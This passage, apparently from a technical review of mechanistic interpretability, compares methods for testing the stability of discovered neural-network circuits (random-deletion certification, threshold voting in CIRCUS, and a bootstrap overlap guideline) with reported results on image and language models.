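On ImageNet photographs, the best certified circuits of the image network ResNet-101 kept 34% of the components and were 95% accurate, while the best ordinary circuits kept 70% and were 83% accurate. In GPT-2 small, certified and ordinary circuits both answered all the standard test prompts correctly, but the certified ones used fewer edges: 12.9% instead of 30% on the indirect-object task, and 1% instead of 4% on the greater-than task. The researchers reported the best of nine combinations of $\tau$ and $p$ for each language task and test set, so these reductions in edges are probably somewhat optimistic.

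On the image models, the certified circuits also outperformed circuits chosen by majority vote over the same subsamples, so abstaining helped more than averaging alone. Circuits from forty runs on the same images, each with different random deletions, had a mean overlap of 0.97. This indicates that 1,000 subsamples are enough, but the runs did not test how the circuits would vary with new images. When the researchers repeated circuit discovery on other image datasets, the certified circuits generally overlapped more than the ordinary ones. They did not report structural overlap for the language circuits, so those results cannot be compared directly with the bootstrap results of Méloux and colleagues.

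The method takes little compute if the algorithm averages scores over examples, because it can compute each example's scores once and reuse them in every subsample. For ResNet-101, this cut the time for 1,000 subsamples from about 1,007 seconds to 2.4 seconds, compared with one second for an ordinary circuit.

### Voting across pruning thresholds

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) varies the pruning thresholds and leaves the data unchanged. It starts from an attribution graph, which estimates how a model's learned features influence each other and the output on one prompt. It then prunes this graph with several combinations of node and edge thresholds. An edge's stability score is the share of these combinations in which it remains in the graph. Edges with a score of 1 form the consensus circuit, those with a score of at least 0.5 but below 1 count as contingent, and those below 0.5 count as noise.

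Parekh pairs a strict node threshold with a loose edge threshold, and a loose node threshold with a strict edge threshold, so that the combinations are not all stricter or looser versions of one another. If they were, voting would return the circuit from the strictest combination.

Parekh states that the method gives no guarantee about false discoveries. It also cannot detect sampling error, because every vote comes from the same graph. An edge whose score is much too high because of approximation error could survive every combination of pruning thresholds and count as stable. The stability scores show only how much the circuit depends on the thresholds the researcher tried.

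With nine combinations, the pruned circuits had a mean Jaccard index of 0.33 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 on Llama-3.2-1B, so the selected circuit depended heavily on the thresholds. The consensus circuits were about 40 times smaller than the union of the pruned circuits and retained 81% of the total edge weight on Gemma and 89% on Llama. On 47 of 50 Gemma prompts, they retained more weight than the same number of edges selected by influence ranking, but they beat random edges from the union on only 37. With five combinations, they beat random edges on only 20 of 50. Since random edges were the harder baseline, retained weight may not be a good measure of a circuit's quality.

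A patching test on 20 prompts gave stronger evidence. Parekh patched the consensus nodes with their activations from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the logits moved towards that answer. The average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for random nodes and 1.6 for nodes with similar influence. Patching all nodes in the union gave a shift of 34.2. The consensus nodes therefore affect the answer, but the test does not show that the same nodes would be important on other prompts.

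| Method | What it varies | When it keeps an edge | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Ten bootstrap datasets | The interval for its mean lies beyond a threshold | None |
| Anani and colleagues | 1,000 random subsets | Its selection probability is above $\tau$ | The majority decision survives up to $r$ edits |
| Parekh | Pruning thresholds on one graph | It survives every combination | None |

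Random deletion is the most developed of the three methods for handling sampling error, but its parameters have to be chosen carefully when the dataset is small. Voting across thresholds is a useful addition when the cut-off is arbitrary. None of the methods corrects a score that is biased in the same direction in every sample.

### A minimum overlap of 0.8

Méloux and colleagues suggest, as a tentative guideline, calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. When two circuits of equal size have an index of 0.8, each shares eight-ninths of its edges with the other. Only one of the eight settings in their bootstrap results meets the guideline, and its circuit has a single edge.

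One hundred resamples are enough to estimate the mean. Even in the most variable setting, indirect objects in Llama-3.2-1B, the standard error with 100 resamples is below 0.05. More resamples would lower it further, but would not reduce the error caused by a small dataset.

A single overlap threshold is hard to justify for circuits of different sizes. If two circuits have the same number of edges, and that number is below nine, swapping one edge is enough to put their overlap below 0.8. Two random circuits that each contain 90% of a model's edges have an expected overlap of about 0.82. A fairer test would compare the observed overlap with that of random circuits of the same size.

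A circuit can also pass when the scoring method is biased or a template outside the dataset would produce a different circuit. The guideline is therefore useful as a warning about sampling error, but passing it does not show that a circuit is correct.

Publishing how often each edge appears in the resampled circuits would be more informative than a pass or fail. If the cut-off is fixed and errors are roughly normal, an edge appears in about 84% of resamples when its estimated score is one standard error above the cut-off, and in about 98% when it is two standard errors above. In the 20-edge example, 14 edges would have frequencies near 100% and 12 would have frequencies near 50%. Readers could then rely on the 14 and treat the others as undecided.
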